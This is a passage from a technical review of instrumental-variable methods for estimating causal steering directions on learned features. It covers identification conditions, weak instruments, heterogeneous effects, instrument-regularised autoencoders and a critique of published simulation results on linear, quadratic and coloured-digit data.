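The term with η has dropped out because Z is independent of it. Under the rank conditions, the only solution is Pᵀθ̃ = θ.

Pushing the learned features by s·u moves the true features by s·P⁻¹u, which changes the outcome by s·θᵀP⁻¹u. Since θᵀP⁻¹ = θ̃ᵀ, the gain is s·θ̃ᵀu = s·‖θ̃‖.

The choice of basis in step 2 does not matter, because rotating the columns of L changes the learned features and their coefficients but not Lu, the push to the input. The units of X still affect the size of the gain, but not its sign.

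The theory assumes that V is at right angles to B, which is unlikely to hold in real records. Lin and colleagues offer a partial defence, observing that any part of V that falls within B's directions can be relabelled as part of U. The algebra works, but steering then also requires that a change in one of those directions has the same effect on the outcome whatever produced it. This may fail if "six sessions" in a record sometimes means that six took place and sometimes that a doctor ordered six. The two look the same in X, and editing the record does not determine which one somebody will carry out.

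Lin and colleagues' algorithm keeps k singular values, one per instrument, but the proof needs r, one per feature. If there are more instruments than features, the extra singular values would be zero with unlimited data. In a real sample they are small but positive, and the corresponding columns of L are noise, so keeping them adds features that the instruments do not move.

### What too few instruments leave undetermined

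Full row rank requires at least as many instruments as instrument-driven features, because each instrument supplies one equation and r unknown effects need r independent equations. Pfister and Peters (2022), in *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables*, state that the coefficient vectors satisfying the instrumental equation form a space whose dimension is the number of features minus the rank of A. The true vector is therefore the only solution when A has full rank.

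Suppose a single instrument shifts two features by the same amount. If the causal direction is (1, 0), the data determine only that θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) all satisfy this equation, and steering along (−1, 2) lowers the outcome. An instrument that shifted only the first feature would determine θ₁ but not θ₂.

This is the usual situation in biology, where Ailer and colleagues want to estimate the effects of thousands of genes or gut organisms using a few drugs or antibiotics. They show that replacing the inverse in the 2SLS formula with a pseudoinverse recovers the projection of θ onto the directions the instruments move. This projection is the shortest vector that satisfies the equation. In the example, it is (0.5, 0.5).

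The projection θ_p is incomplete, but steering along it cannot lower the expected outcome, because the gain from a unit push is θᵀθ_p/‖θ_p‖, which equals ‖θ_p‖. In the example the gain is 0.71, compared with 1 for the causal direction. The same holds for LIRR when k is smaller than r, provided the rest of its model is right, and the push then raises the expected outcome by s·‖θ̃‖. Having too few instruments therefore reduces the gain and makes it impossible to read off the effect of each feature, but does not make the push lower the outcome. If the instruments move only features that don't affect the outcome, the true gain is zero, and the direction computed from a finite sample is noise.

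Researchers have proposed several methods for recovering the missing part. Ailer and colleagues combine experiments that use different instruments, which together cover more directions than any single instrument. Pfister and Peters assume that only a few features affect the outcome, in which case as few instruments as there are such features can be enough. That assumption suits genes better than learned features, because mixing by an unknown P usually turns a vector with many zeros into one with none.

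Another approach uses the shape of the data's distribution. *Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders* (2024) and *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) prove that a single valid instrument can identify the effects of several treatments in linear models with non-normal noise. The 2025 paper's method uses higher-order cumulants, statistics that capture features such as skewness. These are harder to estimate than covariances, and the results don't help if the data are close to normal.

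The number of instruments also limits their usefulness when the outcome is a language model's own output. Random changes to a prompt can serve as instruments that shift the activations of a layer. If D includes that layer at every position from the change onwards, the model's architecture ensures that the change affects the output only through D, so exclusion holds. But 50 such changes can identify effects along at most 50 directions in a layer with 4,000 activations. Researchers can edit those activations directly, so they seldom have a reason to use prompt changes instead.

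### Weak instruments

2SLS can fail badly when the instruments are only weakly relevant, meaning that they move the features only a little. In a finite sample, the first-stage regression fits some of the variation in the confounder U by chance, so the predicted features D̂ carry some of that variation into the second stage. If the instruments explain little of D, this variation makes up a large share of D̂.

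Adding instruments makes it worse unless they bring new information. Suppose that in the one-feature example we spread the influence of Z over K separate instruments, which still contribute a variance of 1 to D, and use n cases. By chance, the first stage also reproduces a share K/n of the variance of U. For large samples, the 2SLS estimate comes out near

1 − 3(K/n)/(1 + K/n)

With K/n = 0.1 this is 0.73, and with K/n = 0.5 it is zero. At K = n the first stage fits every case perfectly, so D̂ equals D and the estimate is −1/2, the OLS slope. *The First-stage F Test with Many Weak Instruments* (2023) restates a related result for many instruments whose influence on the features shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In that setting, 2SLS and OLS converge to the same wrong value, which would be −2 in this example.

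The usual check is the first-stage F statistic, which tests whether the instruments' coefficients are all zero. For a single feature, *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) gives Staiger and Stock's 1997 rule of thumb that instruments are weak if F is below 10, in which case 2SLS estimates and their confidence intervals are unreliable. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) explains the rule as roughly a test, at the 5 per cent level, of whether the bias of 2SLS is at most a tenth that of OLS. Stock and Yogo later tabulated more exact thresholds. In the one-feature example with 100 cases, F averages about 100 if Z's first-stage coefficient is 1, and about 10 if it is 0.3.

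Instrument strength is best judged by how much the instruments move the combination of features they move least. In LIRR, the smallest singular value in S gives a first indication of this. A separate F-statistic for each feature is not enough, because two features may both respond strongly to the instruments but always move together. The data then contain almost no information about the effect of moving one without the other.

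Steering is especially sensitive to this weakest combination, because the largest coefficients dominate the normalised direction even when they are large only because of noise. Suppose the instruments move one learned feature with strength 1 and another with strength 0.1. Only the first feature affects the outcome, with an effect of 1, and η has a standard deviation of 3. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.09 for the first coefficient and 0.95 for the second. If the second coefficient is off by one standard error, the push achieves only about 73 per cent of the best possible gain. If the second feature's other variation has variance 1, its F statistic would be about 11, so the instruments would pass the usual check.

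Estimating the first and second stages on different cases can help. *Two-Sample IV* (2026) finds that weak instruments then pull the estimate towards zero rather than towards the OLS estimate, and that Stock and Yogo's thresholds still apply. With a single feature, this does not change which way to steer, but with several features the coefficients may shrink by different amounts, which can change the direction.

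### When effects differ between cases

All of this assumes that θ is the same for everyone. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) calls that assumption generally unrealistic in medicine, since severely affected patients may benefit either more or less from a treatment than others.

Imbens and Angrist show that a valid instrument can give an estimate of zero for a programme that helps everyone, if it moves some people into the programme and others out. Suppose a change in Z brings in 30 per cent of people, whose outcome rises by 1, and takes out another 10 per cent, who would have gained 3. The average outcome changes by 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0, so the instrumental estimate is zero.

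Imbens and Angrist's remedy is to assume monotonicity, which means that the instrument moves nobody in the opposite direction to everyone else. The instrumental estimate is then the average effect among people whose treatment the instrument changes, which they call the local average treatment effect. In the draft lottery, these are the men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one. The data cannot confirm monotonicity, and the assumption sometimes fails for ordinary reasons. In one of their examples, one of two officials screens each applicant for a social programme. Even if the second official is more lenient overall, monotonicity requires that official to accept every applicant the first would have accepted, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently.

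The local average is a problem for steering because the push goes to everyone. If the instrument shifts case i's feature by πᵢ and the feature's effect on that case is θᵢ, the instrumental estimate is

E[πᵢθᵢ]/E[πᵢ]

An instrument can satisfy all three conditions and monotonicity and still give an estimate with the opposite sign to the average effect. In a hypothetical ward with equal numbers of mild and severe burn patients, an extra therapist adds 3 sessions for each mild patient and 1 for each severe patient. Each session raises the healing score of mild patients by 1 but lowers that of severe patients, whose skin is more fragile, by 2. The instrumental estimate is (3 × 1 − 1 × 2)/4 = 0.25, so the analyst recommends more therapy. But the average effect across all patients is −0.5, so giving everyone an extra session would lower the average healing score.

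If the instrument shifts every case equally, the πᵢ cancel and the estimate is the plain average effect. This holds in LIRR's model, D = AZ + U, because the matrix A is the same for everyone. An analyst can partly check whether A is the same across groups, such as younger and older patients, by running the first stage separately for each. Large differences in A would be a reason to estimate a direction for each group instead of pushing everyone the same way.

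The requirements are stricter with several features. According to *Interacting Treatments with Endogenous Takeup* (2023), Bhuller and Sigstad proved that 2SLS gives a properly weighted average of each treatment's effects only if a version of monotonicity holds and there are "no cross effects". Roughly, the variation that 2SLS uses to estimate one treatment's effect must not also move people into or out of other treatments.

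Even proper weights do not restore the guarantee of Theorem 3.1, because each feature can have different weights and the estimated vector need not be parallel to the average effects. Suppose the average effects are (1, 0.5) and the instrumental estimate is (0.5, 1). In these coordinates, steering along the estimate raises the average outcome by 0.89 per unit step. But in the coordinates that reversed the OLS push earlier, where M had −0.9 off the diagonal, their inner product is −0.125, so the push lowers the average outcome.

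## Theory: keeping an instrument valid when the features are learned

On the burn ward, staffing fails as an instrument for therapy sessions if well-staffed weeks also bring more dressing changes. If the records include dressing changes, the analyst can add them to the regression as a second feature, which closes the extra path from staffing to the outcome. But an encoder that compresses the records may drop the dressing changes, and the exclusion restriction then fails even though nothing on the ward has changed.

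### How compression breaks a valid instrument

Lin and colleagues explain the problem with three causal graphs. In the first, the instrument Z affects the whole treatment X, X affects the outcome Y, and the hidden confounder U affects both X and Y. Z affects Y only through X, so Z is a valid instrument for X as a whole, but X has more coordinates than there are instruments.

The second graph replaces X with a short summary D. Patients still receive the parts of the treatment that D leaves out. If Z changes one of those parts, and that part affects Y, then Z affects Y by a path outside D.

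In the third graph, Z affects X only through D, which is what a good summary should achieve. D need not contain everything that matters for the outcome. For example, a patient's age may affect healing and be missing from D, but staffing does not change anyone's age, so age becomes part of η and η stays independent of Z. The encoder may therefore drop anything the instruments don't affect.

Principal component analysis (PCA) and plain autoencoders ignore this rule because they don't use Z. PCA keeps the directions in which X varies most, and a plain autoencoder keeps whatever best helps it reconstruct X, but an instrument may account for only a small share of the variation in X.

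Suppose the numbers of therapists (Z₁) and nurses (Z₂) on duty vary independently with variance 1, and

D₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ + U₁ (therapy sessions)

D₂ = Z₂ + U₂ (dressing changes)

Y = D₁ − 3D₂ + η

Each therapy session raises the healing score by 1, and each dressing change lowers the score by 3 because it disturbs new skin. With both features in the regression, 2SLS recovers both effects. If sessions vary much more than dressing changes, an encoder that outputs one number will roughly encode the number of sessions. We calculate that 2SLS on sessions alone converges to −0.5. An analyst using that estimate would cut therapy, which would lower the score by 1 for each session removed.

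An overidentification test could detect this mistake, because the therapists alone give an estimate of 1 and the nurses alone give −2. But the test needs more instruments than features, and people often compress X to as many features as they have instruments, as Lin and colleagues did for their PCA baseline, so they can't run it.

Compression can also destroy the instruments' relevance. If the instruments change only the colour of a handwritten digit, and the encoder uses its few dimensions to represent the digit's shape, the features will contain almost no instrument-driven variation for 2SLS to use.

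### The loss of the instrument-regularised autoencoder

LIRR avoids these failures in linear models by taking its features from a regression of X on Z. For nonlinear models, Lin and colleagues propose the instrument-regularised autoencoder (IRAE). They keep LIRR's equation D = AZ + U and replace the other two with

X = f(D, V)

Y = h(D) + η

where f is invertible and V is still the part of the treatment that Z does not move. An encoder e splits X into learned features D̃ and a remainder Ṽ, and a decoder f̃ turns the two back into X. Let Ũ = D̃ − AZ − c be the part of D̃ that a linear function of Z does not predict. Training minimises

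E‖X − f̃(D̃, Ṽ)‖² + λ E‖D̃ − AZ − c‖² + μ₁ R(Ũ, Z) + μ₂ R(Z, Ṽ) + μ₃ [c₁ R(D̃, Ṽ) + c₂ R(Ũ, Ṽ) + c₃ R(Ũ, Z, Ṽ)]

Here R is a penalty that is small when the variables inside it are independent.

- The reconstruction term stops the encoder from throwing information away. Without it, an encoder that always returned zero would satisfy every other term perfectly.
- The λ term keeps material that Z does not move out of D̃, since such material adds to the prediction error.
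- The μ₁ term stops the encoder from bending the features. Suppose it stretches large values of D. A linear regression still leaves a Ũ that is uncorrelated with Z, but Ũ is now more spread out where Z is large, and this penalty responds to that.
- The μ₂ term keeps instrument-driven content out of Ṽ. It protects the exclusion restriction most directly, because the instrumental regression uses only D̃.
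- The μ₃ terms stop D̃ and Ṽ from sharing information. If Ṽ held a copy of the number of sessions, the decoder would receive the raised number from D̃ and the old one from Ṽ, and the treatment might hardly change.

The loss does not include the outcome Y, so training cannot tune the features to produce a result the analyst hopes for. Training also cannot make an invalid instrument valid. If well-staffed wards help patients recover through something that isn't in the records, no encoder of those records will restore exclusion.

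The penalties are only as good as the measure of dependence used in R. Lin and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares variables through a chosen similarity function called a kernel. In their image experiments, they chose a linear kernel for speed and acknowledge that it may miss nonlinear dependence. A linear kernel detects only correlation, and the residual from a least-squares fit of D̃ on Z is already uncorrelated with Z, so the μ₁ penalty adds very little with this kernel.

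### What the theorems assume and promise

Theorem 4.5 of Lin and colleagues says that a suitable encoder recovers the true features up to an invertible linear map, D̃ = PD. Besides the model above, it assumes that:

- Z, U and V are jointly independent;
- A has full row rank, as for LIRR;
- f is differentiable with bounded derivatives, and Z varies continuously over some open region;
- the encoder and decoder reconstruct X exactly, and D̃ equals a full-rank linear function of Z plus a remainder independent of Z;
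- D is bounded complete for Z, which means that the only bounded function of D with an average of zero at every value of Z is zero itself.

The last condition requires instruments rich enough that no pattern in D averages out to zero at every value of Z. According to Lin and colleagues, this holds if AZ has a continuous distribution over the whole feature space and U has a continuous density whose characteristic function (its Fourier transform) is smooth and never zero. Normal noise meets the requirement on U, but uniform noise does not.

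The average of D̃ at each value of Z is a linear function of Z by construction, so its slope is constant. By the chain rule, the average slope of D̃ with respect to D must then be the same at every value of Z. Bounded completeness implies that this slope is itself constant, so D̃, averaged over V, is a linear function of D. Any remaining influence of V on D̃ would only add prediction error, so minimising the error removes it.

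The theorem as stated has a gap. Halving both D̃ and A quarters the prediction error, and the decoder can undo the halving, so no encoder attains the minimum. The proof compares only encoders with the same A, so the result holds once the scale of A is fixed. In practice, training could lower the λ term by shrinking D̃ instead of cleaning it, so it makes sense to standardise D̃.

Theorem 4.8 concerns the push. The analyst looks for a function h̃ that satisfies E[Y − h̃(D̃) | Z] = 0, averages its gradient over all cases, and steers along the result after scaling it to unit length. The theorem promises that a step of size s changes the expected outcome by

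s·‖(P⁻¹)ᵀE[∇h(D)]‖ + O(s²)

This requires further assumptions, including that D can take any value, that the learned Ũ, Ṽ and Z are jointly independent, and that h has a bounded second derivative.

Because of the O(s²) term, the theorem guarantees a gain only for small steps. If the average gradient of h̃ has length g and the curvature of h̃ never exceeds M, we can show that the push helps on average whenever s is below 2g/M. For example, if h(D) = D − D²/2 and D averages zero, the gain is s − s²/2, which peaks at s = 1 and falls to zero at s = 2. For larger s, pushing along the correct causal direction lowers the outcome on average.

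The guarantee also covers only the distribution of V given U, so a push on D̃ may still change V in individual cases. With text, steering for politeness could move one answer from topic A to topic B and another from B to A without contradicting the theorem.

### Would a language model's activations qualify?

Imagine a tutoring service in which X is a language model's activations while it writes an explanation, and Y is whether the student then solves a test problem. The student's prior knowledge is a hidden confounder because it affects both the question the model receives and the test result. Suppose the service has some randomised instrument Z.

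Randomisation makes Z independent of U and V, but the theorem also requires U and V to be independent of each other. V would include the topic of the question, and U would include every reason, other than Z, why explanations differ in length or detail. Hard topics get longer explanations, so U and V are almost certainly related. LIRR allows this dependence, but the nonlinear theory does not, and independence of U and V is probably its least plausible assumption for text.

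Bounded completeness also rules out the most convenient instruments. For example, if Z is a random choice among ten instructions, it takes only ten values. Many nonzero functions of a continuous D average to zero at each of those values, so completeness fails.

Exact reconstruction is easier to approach because Ṽ can be as large as necessary. It is less realistic when D comes from a sparse autoencoder, which normally leaves a reconstruction error. The instrument may move activations that end up in that error, creating another path outside D.

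The equation D = AZ + U holds only if an instruction shifts the features by the same amount for every question, which seems unlikely. The theorems are more useful for deciding what to penalise than for guaranteeing anything about real activations. Of the instruments considered below, only random perturbations come close to meeting the conditions on Z.

### Where an instrument for a model's features could come from

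The instruments considered here are for outcomes in the world, such as the student's test result.

**Random prompt wording** is easy to implement. The service could add a randomly chosen hidden instruction to each prompt, for example to include a worked example. Random assignment ensures independence, and regressing the features on the instruction tests relevance. Exclusion is the condition most likely to fail, because a reworded prompt changes many features at once. An instruction to include a worked example also makes the answer longer, changes its tone and leaves less room for theory. If D contains a feature for worked examples but not one for length, any effect of length on learning bypasses D.

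Adding the missing features to D requires more instruments, and ten wordings give only nine contrasts, enough for at most nine features. *Robustness and efficiency of covariate adjusted linear instrumental variable estimators* (2015) uses Z and its product with a covariate as instruments for an exposure and its product with the same covariate. The service could try something similar by multiplying the wording by the question's topic. This requires that the wording move the features differently in different topics and that the features have the same effect on learning in each topic.

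**Random assignment of users to model variants** is convenient because companies already run such tests. But two variants usually differ in speed, factual knowledge and how often they refuse, and all of these can affect a student without appearing in D. If D comes from a middle layer and the variants have different later layers, identical features produce different text, so the assignment affects the student by a path that skips D. D is hard to measure consistently because a direction in one variant's activations may not mean the same thing in another's. Running one fixed encoder on the finished text would solve this measurement problem but not the others. A test of two variants also supplies only one instrument.

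**Random perturbations of the activations** fit the theory best. The researcher draws a random vector Z and adds it to the activations, so Z is independent of the student by design. If D is the activation vector at that point, it shifts by exactly Z. Exclusion holds if D covers the whole layer at every position the perturbation changes. It fails if D omits some of those positions, or if D is an SAE code and part of the noise ends up in the SAE's reconstruction error.

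Control engineers use the same idea. *Data-Driven Covariance Steering with Output Feedback* (2026) estimates from noisy measurements how a system responds to its controls, using the known current and past control inputs as instruments in 2SLS. The paper reports that this estimator performs poorly in small samples, and keeps another estimator for those cases.

Small samples would be a problem for the tutoring service too. Suppose it perturbs all 4,000 activations of a layer, and the perturbations explain 1 per cent of the variance in test results. Under a linear model, we calculate that it would need about 400,000 answers to find a direction that achieves 71 per cent of the best possible gain. If it perturbed only 50 chosen directions, and these perturbations also explained 1 per cent of the variance, about 5,000 answers would be enough to achieve 71 per cent of the best gain possible within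 those 50 directions. Stronger perturbations would reduce the number of answers needed but make the tutor's explanations worse for real students.

When the noise enters D directly, a regression of Y on Z gives the causal direction without a first stage, so this setup is a randomised experiment on the features. That may partly explain why 2SLS has attracted little interest in steering research. A brief search found no study that used 2SLS to build a steering vector for a language model, although one may well exist.

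### Constructing or repairing an instrument from existing data

Analysts who cannot randomise have to find an instrument in data they already have. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) uses a group of language-model agents to propose candidates, though someone still has to argue that they satisfy exclusion and independence.

Dean and colleagues try to construct the instrument from the observed covariates, such as a patient's medical record before treatment. Their network, ZNet, splits these covariates into an instrument part and a confounder part. In their example, doctors see patients more or less at random and differ in how readily they treat. The record may not name the doctor, but the timing of visits, the tests ordered and the wording of notes can reveal who it was.

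Training rewards ZNet for predicting the treatment from the instrument part, and the outcome from the treatment and the confounder part. It penalises dependence between the two parts, and between the instrument part and the outcome's residual, which is what remains after predicting the outcome from all the covariates and the treatment. ZNet also assumes that the hidden confounder does not influence the covariates, which is a strong assumption for medical records.

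A low correlation between the residual and the instrument part does not show that the instrument is valid, because with enough data the residual from the best prediction is uncorrelated with every function of the covariates. A valid instrument can also help to predict the outcome. In the one-feature example, Y = D − 3U and U = D − Z, so Y = −2D + 3Z, and D and Z together predict Y exactly. The reward for predicting the outcome therefore favours putting Z in the confounder part, where it cannot serve as an instrument.

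Dean and colleagues tested ZNet on 180 datasets with real covariates from a study of premature infants and simulated treatments and outcomes. With ZNet's instruments and DeepIV, a neural-network version of 2SLS, the mean error in the estimated average effect was 41 per cent of the true effect. A network that does not adjust for hidden confounding had an error of 44 per cent, a small difference given standard errors of about 3 percentage points each. Using ZNet's instruments with the estimator from *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020), which learns the features used in both stages, gave an error of 54 per cent.

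ZNet had an error of 13 per cent on simulated treatments and outcomes based on 35,463 electrocardiograms, compared with 67 per cent for OLS. But the learned instrument had a correlation of about 0.25 with one of the hidden confounders, age and sex. In the one-feature example, a correlation of that size would lower the instrumental estimate from 1 to 0.4. Dean and colleagues advise caution and say they cannot guarantee valid instruments.

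*Addressing Instrument-Outcome Confounding in Mendelian Randomization through Representation Learning* (Huang, Robinson and Locatello, 2026) starts with a partly invalid instrument. Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants as instruments for risk factors such as diabetes. A person's variants depend partly on ancestry, which may also affect health in other ways, so the variants are not independent of the hidden confounder.

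Huang and colleagues' method needs data from several environments, such as populations with different ancestry. It assumes that the variants mix a valid component W with an invalid component V, and that the two are independent in every population. W must have the same distribution in every population, while the distribution of V must change enough between populations for the method to tell them apart. The method trains an autoencoder on the variants and requires part of its code to have the same distribution in every population. Huang and colleagues prove that, if the mixing is polynomial and the code is large enough, this part recovers W up to an invertible linear map and a constant, which is sufficient for 2SLS.

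The method was tested on 652 real genetic variants from one region of the genome, with 8,000 people sampled from each of two ancestry groups. The exposures and outcomes were simulated. Ordinary 2SLS had a bias of up to 0.3, and adjusting for the group label reduced the bias without removing it. With the learned instrument, the bias was close to zero.

The simulation satisfied the most important assumption, that the distribution of the confounded component differs between populations. If a confounder had the same distribution in every population, its trace in the variants would also look invariant, and the method could mistake it for W. The method also addresses only independence. It assumes that W affects the outcome only through the exposure, and the fact that W has the same distribution in every population is not evidence for this. Huang and colleagues also prove that if the instrument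 does not contain a valid component that is independent of the rest, no function of the instrument is valid.

The tutoring service might use this method if students wrote their own instructions instead of receiving random ones, though randomising the instructions is easier to defend. The method would need some aspect of the wording that has the same distribution in every school and is unrelated to what students already know.

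### Changing the instrument instead of the features

*Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same model as IRAE, but intervenes on Z and lets D follow. It calls direct interventions on latent features "inherently ill-defined". On the burn ward, a manager can put more therapists on duty, but adding a vector to D̃ may correspond to a treatment that nobody knows how to carry out. Activations are an exception, because a researcher can set them exactly.

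If all effects are linear, steering through Z does not require learned features. The expected outcome is θᵀAz plus a constant, so the best direction to change Z is Aᵀθ, which an ordinary regression of Y on Z estimates. Features become useful when the effect of D on Y is nonlinear and someone wants to try values of Z outside the range of the data. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that a regression of Y on Z cannot determine the expected outcome at those values.

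The Rep4Ex method trains an autoencoder under the constraint that the average of the learned features is a linear function of Z. Under regularity conditions, an invertible encoder satisfies this constraint exactly when it recovers D up to an invertible linear map and a constant. Rep4Ex then regresses the learned features on Z, keeps the residuals, and fits Y as a function of the features plus a function of the residuals. The second function absorbs the confounding. In the one-feature example, where D = Z + U, the residual is U, and regressing Y on D and U gives the correct coefficients, 1 and −3.

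To predict the outcome at a new value of Z, Rep4Ex shifts the features by the amount the linear relation implies and averages the first function over the residuals. This works if the residuals vary enough that the data already contain feature values as extreme as those the new Z would produce. In simulations with up to ten features, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained on values of Z between −1 and 1 and tested on values between −3 and −1. Rep4Ex's errors were much lower than those of a neural network that regressed Y on Z, and close to those of a version that used the true features.

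Rep4Ex assumes that X is a function of D alone, with no counterpart to V. For the tutoring service, D would therefore have to include the topic of the question and everything else that varies in the activations, and the instruments would have to move all of it. IRAE can leave things like the topic in Ṽ.

Rep4Ex also requires someone to change Z for each new case, whereas IRAE, like LIRR, needs Z only to estimate the direction. With IRAE, a hospital could use last year's variation in staffing to choose better treatments this year, without changing its staffing again.

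## Simulations in which the true effect is known

The theorems for LIRR and IRAE assume unlimited data, and the IRAE theorems also assume perfect training. In a simulation, researchers can drop both assumptions and still check the answer, because they write the equations that generate the data. They therefore know θ and can calculate the outcome after any push.

Lin and colleagues tested their methods on linear data, quadratic data and coloured images of digits. The designs and results below come from their June 2025 revision of the paper. In the abstract of a 2026 conference version, they also mention a validation on large-scale semi-synthetic data, which normally means real inputs with simulated outcomes.

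The results tables compare encoders, all steered by 2SLS, and the researchers calculate each new outcome from the decoded treatment. No table includes an OLS direction, so the comparisons test whether the encoder keeps what the instruments change, not whether steering with an instrument works better than steering with OLS.

### Linear data

The linear data have four instruments, four features and a treatment record X of 50, 100 or 500 numbers. Each run draws new values of A, B and θ and simulates 10,000 cases, of which 80 per cent are used for fitting. Lin and colleagues ran each design 100 times and compared LIRR with the top four principal components of X. The table gives the average gain for three of the settings, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

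| Design | Numbers in X | LIRR | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent U and V | 500 | 1.04 (0.97) | 1.01 (1.08) |
| Correlated U, independent V | 100 | 4.08 (3.60) | 2.40 (3.57) |
| Correlated U, independent V | 500 | 1.70 (1.60) | 0.90 (1.40) |

LIRR also beat PCA when both U and V were correlated, with a mean of 4.08 against 2.40 over 100 runs, a gap too large to be due to chance. But LIRR's standard deviation was almost as large as its mean, so it may have lowered the outcome in some runs. Theorem 3.1 rules this out only for unlimited data.

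PCA does as well as LIRR in the first row because U has a standard deviation of 20 in every feature there. D then accounts for most of the variation in X, and PCA's top four components give nearly the same directions as LIRR. When U is correlated, it varies in only three of the four dimensions of D. Only the instruments move the remaining dimension, and they move it so little that PCA picks up noise instead.

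The reported gains seem too large for the step size of 1 that the paper gives. With B and θ drawn as described, we calculate that a push of length 1 on a record of 500 numbers can raise the outcome by only about 0.08 on average, even in the best direction. The reported gains are more than ten times that, so the actual step was probably larger, or the code rescaled X. The comparison between LIRR and PCA still holds, but the absolute numbers mean little. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gains for longer records to the curse of dimensionality. A simpler explanation is that each feature is spread over more numbers in a longer record, so a push of fixed length moves it less. This alone should cut the gain by a factor of about 2.2 between 100 and 500 numbers, and LIRR's gain fell by a factor of 2.4.

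A more serious problem is that the instruments are weak in the design with independent U and V. The entries of A have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the four instruments contribute a variance of about 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 to each feature, while U contributes 20² = 400. The instruments explain about 0.01 per cent of each feature's variance. With 8,000 cases, we calculate an average first-stage F of about 1.2. Instruments with no effect on the features would average 1, and the rule-of-thumb minimum is 10. With instruments this weak, 2SLS estimates scatter widely around the OLS value instead of θ.

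Even LIRR's first step, the regression of X on Z, returns mostly noise. The true coefficients are typically 0.2 in size, and the standard errors of their estimates are about 0.46. LIRR still finds roughly the right part of the record, because most of that noise comes from U, which enters X through the same matrix B as the instruments.

Steering nevertheless raised the outcome on average because the confounding is mild. The outcome includes the sum of the four confounders, so OLS converges to almost exactly θ + (1, 1, 1, 1). Since θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, we calculate that steering along this OLS direction would achieve about 67 per cent of the best possible gain on average and lower the outcome in only about 6 per cent of runs. A positive average gain in this design is therefore not evidence that the instruments helped.

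The design with correlated U is a better test of LIRR. The paper prints both limits of the uniform variables used to build U as −1, presumably a typo. If the limits are −1 and 1, the variance of U in each feature is about 1, and a typical first-stage F for the true features is around 80.

### Quadratic data

In the quadratic simulations, X is a mixture of the four features, their squares and their pairwise products, plus noise. The outcome is still linear in the features. Lin and colleagues ran each of three designs 30 times, with 10,000 cases per run. The designs again differ in whether U and V are correlated. The table shows average gains, with standard deviations in brackets.

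| Encoder | Independent U and V | Correlated U | Correlated U and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.13 (0.32) | 0.05 (0.30) | 0.08 (0.24) |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 (2.20) | 0.84 (1.16) | 0.78 (1.73) |
| iVAE | 0.27 (0.37) | 0.12 (0.25) | 0.17 (0.29) |
| LIRR | 3.51 (2.05) | 3.47 (1.97) | 3.57 (2.13) |
| IRAE, λ term only | 6.11 (7.16) | 2.29 (7.00) | 4.90 (6.33) |
| IRAE, λ and μ₁ terms | 6.42 (5.26) | 4.62 (5.05) | 5.80 (7.10) |
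| IRAE, all terms | 5.77 (4.77) | 6.53 (6.01) | 4.91 (4.00) |

PCA fails here because it keeps the components with the most variance, which in this design consist mostly of squares and products of features. A feature has a variance of about 4, its square about 32, and a product of two features about 16. The squares and products are uncorrelated with the instruments, since a square is equally large whether the instrument pushes the feature up or down. The instruments are therefore irrelevant to PCA's features, and the direction 2SLS returns is noise.

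LIRR does much better, although its equations are wrong for these data. Regressing X on Z picks out only the part of X that responds linearly to the instruments, and that part comes from the features themselves.

The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) gains no more than the plain autoencoder, even though its encoder and decoder both receive the instruments Z as input. Access to the instruments is therefore not enough by itself. One possible reason is that the decoder can take the instrument-driven content directly from Z, so the features can carry less of it. The λ term in IRAE instead requires Z to predict the features, and this term alone accounts for most of IRAE's advantage in two of the three designs.

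The simulations don't settle whether the other penalties help. IRAE with all terms has the highest average when only U is correlated, but the version with only λ and μ₁ has a higher average in the other two designs. The standard errors are around 1, so most of these differences could be due to chance. This is a little disappointing for the μ₂ term, which is meant to protect the exclusion restriction.

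It is also hard to say how much better IRAE is than LIRR. Each network learns its own feature scale, and the smaller that scale is, the more a step of a given size changes the treatment. A higher gain can therefore reflect a larger change in treatment rather than a better direction. This matters less for the comparison with PCA, whose gains are close to zero.

The quadratic data also contain very little confounding. The entries of A now have a standard deviation of 1, and U has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the instruments account for about 99 per cent of a typical feature's variance. An ordinary regression on the true features would usually be almost right. These runs therefore provide evidence about how to compress a treatment, but almost none about how to deal with a hidden confounder.

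### Coloured digits

For the image experiments, Lin and colleagues took greyscale pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and coloured them. The picture is the treatment X, and the instruments and confounders determine the amounts of red, green and blue. In the simplest design with three instruments, the red channel is

red = 0.5 + αZ₁ + βU₁

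cut off at 0 and 1, with the same formula for green and blue using Z₂, U₂ and Z₃, U₃. The loadings α and β are random numbers between 0.1 and 0.7. The shape of the digit has no connection with the instruments or the outcome.

Lin and colleagues score a push by decoding the picture, separating the digit from the background with a clustering algorithm, and comparing the digit's colour with its colour in the original picture, measured the same way. The score therefore also counts any colour the autoencoder loses. The table gives the average change over 40 runs after a step of 1. Case 1 uses a convolutional network, and the other three use a simpler dense network with ten latent numbers.

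| Case | Outcome Y | Plain autoencoder | IRAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two instruments) | red + green + blue | −0.41 | 1.05 |
| 2 (three instruments) | red + green + blue | −0.37 | 1.54 |
| 3 (three instruments) | red + green + blue − U₁ − U₂ − U₃ | −0.37 | 1.58 |
| 4 (three mixed instruments) | red − U₁ | −0.10 | 0.55 |

In Cases 1 and 2, the outcome Y is a function of the three colours alone. The variables U affect Y only by changing the colours, so they do not confound the relation between colour and outcome. An ordinary regression of Y on the colours would return exactly the true effects, (1, 1, 1). Only Cases 3 and 4 have a confounded outcome.

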